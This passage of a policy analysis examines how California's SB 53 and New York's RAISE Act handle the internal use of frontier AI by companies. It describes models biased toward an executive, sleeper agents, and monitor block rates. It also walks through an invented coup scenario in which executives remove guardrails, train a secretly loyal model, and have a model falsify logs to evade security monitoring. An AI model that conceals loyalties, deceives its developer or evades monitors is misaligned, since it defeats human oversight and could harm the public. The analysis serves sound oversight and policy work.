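| Ownership | Required in New York, absent in California | Disclosure statement |

Ownership is the only thing that either law requires companies to report in any detail. A company has to know how much computing power it has used, since that determines whether the laws apply to it, but it doesn't have to disclose the amount to anyone.

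The gaps are widest for models that outsiders never use. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whatever the company discloses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals. It contrasts internal AI use with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug development, where companies must submit detailed trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

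Even an accurate summary can go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can retrain an internal system every day and connect it to new tools. Staff can also copy one assessed system into several variants that then develop differently.

#### Instructions and loyalties

A model's behaviour depends partly on written instructions it reads before each task and partly on training that teaches it whose wishes to put first. Some company staff can change both. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system toward harmful goals, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes and does not change the model's weights, so a company would probably not consider the model "substantially modified".

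Models may also favour an executive without anyone training them to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a test of eight models, each from a different laboratory, on a decision about cutting investment. Models that reported to a chief executive recommended significantly larger cuts when the executive's bonus was at stake. Five of the eight showed the effect clearly. Across the group, the effect varied in size but appeared in every setting, including one where the models worked for an external auditor and were told to be objective. The researchers did not choose the models at random, several of them are small or old, and biased business advice is very different from a conspiracy. Still, neither law requires a company to test for this kind of bias or to disclose whom its internal models are supposed to obey.

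#### Government contracts

If a company makes a special version of a frontier model for the army, the army is presumably a third party, so the company would have to publish a transparency report. But it could redact details of the intended uses to protect national security, and the contract could override California's SB 53. An official who wanted to know which agencies a laboratory works for would probably learn more from public procurement records, at least about unclassified work.

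### What do companies disclose voluntarily?

Neither law requires a company to publish any figures about its internal use of AI. Anthropic published several on 17 September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's statement that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic said Claude was not yet working fully autonomously in any area it had measured.

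Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so that comes to more than 21,000 blocked that month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of those.

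With these figures, an official could ask what the agents were trying to do in the 21,000 blocked decisions and how the company chooses the 50 transcripts that people read. The company might answer both questions in a confidential internal-use summary, but it wouldn't have to.

The figures also have limits. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic based its measure of research partly on Slack messages and other internal records. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. If OpenAI announced a figure of 40%, nobody could be sure that its models were doing more of the research than Anthropic's. The count of agents covers one platform, so it would leave out agents running elsewhere in the company. The figures don't show who was directing the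 agents, either.

Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements, wants other laboratories to publish similar ones, and says it will bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics. No law stops it from dropping these plans. But while it publishes the measurements, the ban on misleading statements probably applies to some of them. The ban would probably cover a false claim that a monitor checks every action, because that claim is about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a false figure for Claude's share of the research, because that figure describes the pace of the work more than its dangers.

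The share of research that AI leads also affects enforcement, because both states rely heavily on staff to notice and report wrongdoing. As models take over more of the work, fewer people see what happens inside the company and can report it.

### Could a company's leaders secretly use a model to gain power?

Two reports from April 2025 describe how this might happen. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. The company might limit access this narrowly for an innocent reason, such as fear of leaks to competitors. The group might plan to seize power from the start, or drift into it from a harmless project. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires helpers and leaves a paper trail, but a capable model could do much of the helpers' work.

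Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three developments that would make it easier for a small group to take over a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only those leaders. A chief executive could order internal models to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until a loyal model was running military equipment. A few people could also keep for themselves a model better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

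The danger Forethought describes depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power. Such AI didn't exist when Forethought wrote its report and may not exist now. Forethought acknowledges wide disagreement about whether and when it will arrive. AI has since improved a good deal at some of these skills, as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity shows. The idea of hiding a loyalty inside a model also has experimental support, because researchers have built "sleeper agents" that conceal their goals until they can act on them. No public evidence suggests that any company's leaders have tried to hide a loyalty in a model.

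This invented case closely follows the two reports. In January 2027, the chief executive of a large frontier developer and two senior researchers take a copy of an unreleased model, remove its guardrails, and tell colleagues that their work is an ordinary research project. They run thousands of copies as agents. Some write messages designed to win over particular legislators and generals, others look for flaws in the software of military drones, and a third group trains the company's next model to put the chief executive's orders first. The executive and researchers hope to sell that next model to the armed forces.

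#### Why the definition of catastrophic risk fits badly

Nearly everything a company has to write under the two laws concerns catastrophic risk, and most of this plan falls outside the definition.

A group could take power without causing the deaths, injuries or property damage that the definition requires. If the chief executive's agents persuaded enough legislators to postpone an election, they would harm democratic government, but the definition doesn't cover that kind of harm. A violent coup could easily pass the threshold, but the model would also have to contribute to it in one of the three listed ways.

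The list doesn't include help with propaganda, political strategy or the design of armed drones. It includes a cyberattack on the drones, but only without meaningful human oversight, so an attack wouldn't count if a researcher approved every step. Three people can't follow thousands of agents, though, and if they gave the agents a general goal and left them alone for a month, a state could argue that nobody was meaningfully supervising them. The definition is therefore more likely to cover the plan if the executives are careless than if they are in full control.

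The last item on the list is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", in the words of the California Legislature, but the model in this case is doing what it is told. The argument that a model leaves the company's control when it obeys a rogue employee might apply to a junior researcher who had stolen access, but it is weaker for a chief executive, whose instructions normally count as the company's own.

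The item fits the final stage of the plan much better. Suppose the armed forces buy the secretly loyal model and install it in their drones, and it then obeys the chief executive instead of their officers. The model has evaded the control of its user, the armed forces. If that could kill more than 50 people, it is a catastrophic risk under both laws. A company that tests its models for hidden loyalties before selling them to the armed forces is arguably assessing such a risk, and would then have to summarise the results in the transparency report. But neither law expressly requires that test.

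If the executives work with the federal government, the exclusion for the government's lawful activities may also apply. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to stage such a coup. In one of its scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize presidential directives, and the courts allow it. A developer that supplied those systems could leave the resulting risk out of its filings because the activity was lawful. An illegal attempt to stay in office would not be exempt, but a company might have to decide what to write before the courts had decided whether the government's conduct was legal.

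#### What each filing might show

The framework gives the state its best chance. Training a secret loyalty into a model changes its weights, so the section on protecting weights from unauthorised modification should apply. But whether a change is unauthorised depends on who the framework says must approve it. If the chief executive can approve changes alone, the changes in this case are authorised. If a security team or board committee must approve them, the three broke the framework by not getting that approval, and the company is liable even if nobody can prove what they were planning.

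In the sections on governance and internal use, a company might also promise to log every use of its strongest model, or to have someone outside management review the logs. Such promises would make the plan much harder to hide, because executives would have to falsify records that other people check. They would not help if the chief executive could appoint and dismiss the reviewers.

The internal-use summary for January to March would probably not mention the plan, since the three have no reason to commission an assessment of what they are doing. The staff who write the summary might describe the model accurately and call its risk low, unaware of the version without guardrails. If the chief executive read the draft and let it go out, the company could hardly claim it made the statement in good faith, but a state would have to find out about the plan before it could argue this.

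An incident report is a little more likely than it first appears. Suppose the executives tell the model to falsify its logs so that the security team won't notice the drone project. The model is then deceiving the company to get around its monitoring. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define this kind of incident by what the model does, with no exception for a model following orders. A security engineer who found the false logs could argue that the company had to report them to both states. The company could answer that the chief executive had approved the deception, or that it did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which raises the same problems with the definition as before. The chief executive might also overrule the engineer.

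The transparency report is due only when the company makes the new model available to the armed forces or another customer. An outside evaluator might discover the loyalty before then, but Forethought expects this to be very difficult, especially if the company is technologically far ahead of its evaluators. If the company uses AI systems to test the new model, those systems could also have the same loyalty.

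New York's disclosure statement might name the chief executive as an owner or a contact, but it would not show who had access to the model.

That leaves the staff, whom California protects when they report a breach of the framework, even if the wider plot is not a catastrophic risk. An engineer might notice that three people were using an unusually large amount of computing power, or that part of the next model's training data was missing from the records. She could report that someone had broken the company's access rules without understanding the plot. But the plot depends on having few such people around, and Forethought points out that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

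Even if a report reached a state in time, neither act would let the officials who received it shut the model down. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the lack of any emergency response among SB 53's weaknesses. Officials would have to call the police or the federal authorities, or ask a court to intervene under another law.

### Is this a fair test of the laws?

California's rules on internal use were designed for a model that disobeys the company, not for one that obeys the wrong person inside it. In their findings, the state's legislators mention "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. In an explainer written soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects the rules on internal use to growing concern about models that evade their safety controls.

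Defenders of the laws can also point out that hacking military equipment and blackmailing officials are already crimes. A company conspiring to commit them would be very unlikely to disclose it in a quarterly filing, even if a law required it to. Investigators with warrants are better equipped to deal with a coup than the staff of an emergency services office.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies, at a time when acting too early or too late is risky. They call it a critical first step and say it should not be the final chapter. On that view, it would be unfair to criticise the law for omitting a danger that may still be years away.

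The gap may still be harmful, though these are good reasons not to call the laws a failure. Criminal investigators need a reason to start looking, and outsiders rarely get one from a company's internal use of AI. The missing information would also help a state deal with the accidents the laws were written for. An official who knew how many agents a company was running, and who could direct them, would be better prepared for another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

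Even filings with little detail would make the plot somewhat harder to carry out. Suppose an employee comes forward in 2029. Investigators could compare her account with the summaries the company sent in 2027 and the frameworks it published that year. If the company wrote in a summary that every use of the model went through its monitors, and investigators found otherwise in the logs, the attorney general could sue over that statement without having to prove that anyone planned a coup. New York's office would also have had three named people to question in the meantime, and a false answer about catastrophic risk could have been a separate violation.

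The liability is weaker than it sounds because the company pays the civil penalties, not the people who lied. A fine that shareholders pay won't deter someone who expects to control a government. The filings probably do more good by involving other people, since somebody has to write each summary and others may check it or answer questions about it. The conspirators must deceive or recruit these people, and either attempt can fail. This advantage will shrink if companies let their models write the filings.

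### What else could companies disclose?

Stix and colleagues propose that a company prepare a system card before using a highly advanced model internally, and share it with the staff who will use the model and with selected government agencies. They also want companies to adopt an internal usage policy that sets out who may use the model, for what purposes and under what restrictions. Governments could receive that policy too, along with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities if national security is at stake.

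In some circumstances, they would add a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where the company uses it. Anything that invalidated the argument or weakened one of its claims would count as an incident, which is a much lower bar than injury or catastrophic harm. For example, if a safety case claimed that only 40 named people could use a model without guardrails, and the company found that a 41st had access, that would be an incident even though nobody was hurt.

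Forethought asks for more information about the people in charge. Its main proposals on disclosure are that companies share:

- what their models can do, including models they use only internally;
- who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power;
- the full instructions that describe how a model should behave, at least for models that do AI research or military work;
- their safeguards against coups, and their own assessment of the risk.

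The second item would be the most useful in the invented case. Thousands of agents need a lot of computing power, and a record showing that three people were using that much would prompt questions. The executives could label their project "safety testing" to avoid those questions. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to have enough access to check that a company's disclosures are accurate and its redactions are justified.

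It also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. The executives in this case would remove that guardrail, so the idea depends on security that even senior executives can't bypass. Forethought recommends such security too, but concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power.

The two reports differ on how much the public should be told. Stix and colleagues would give it only a general outline of a company's internal rules, partly because details of one laboratory's progress could push others to race. Forethought would ideally publish everything and accepts secrecy only where publication would cause other harm, such as to national security. Even then, it wants the information to go to many employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, so that no single recipient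 can suppress it.

The current arrangements are narrow by that standard, because Cal OES and New York's office both belong to the executive branch and legislators see little beyond what those offices pass on. But state offices are outside the federal government, so if a president and a laboratory were working together, an official in Sacramento or Albany might be better placed to raise the alarm than one in Washington.

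Lawmakers could also give regulators the right to demand evidence. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper note that the department would first have to know which company to ask, and may have no reason to ask anyone if a model is used only internally. This power would be more useful if developers regularly submitted a short list of their internal models.

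New York could try to get that list without a new law, because the disclosure statement must contain whatever information the DFS office requires. The office could ask for the name of each frontier model in internal use, the computing power used to train it, and the job titles of those who can use it without guardrails. The companies might object that this goes beyond what the legislature intended for a registration form. The office would need to choose its questions carefully, since a company must renew its statement whenever the information materially changes. The number of agents at work could change every hour, so it belongs in a quarterly summary. The list of people who can remove a model's guardrails should change much less often, and a state would want to know about a sudden change.
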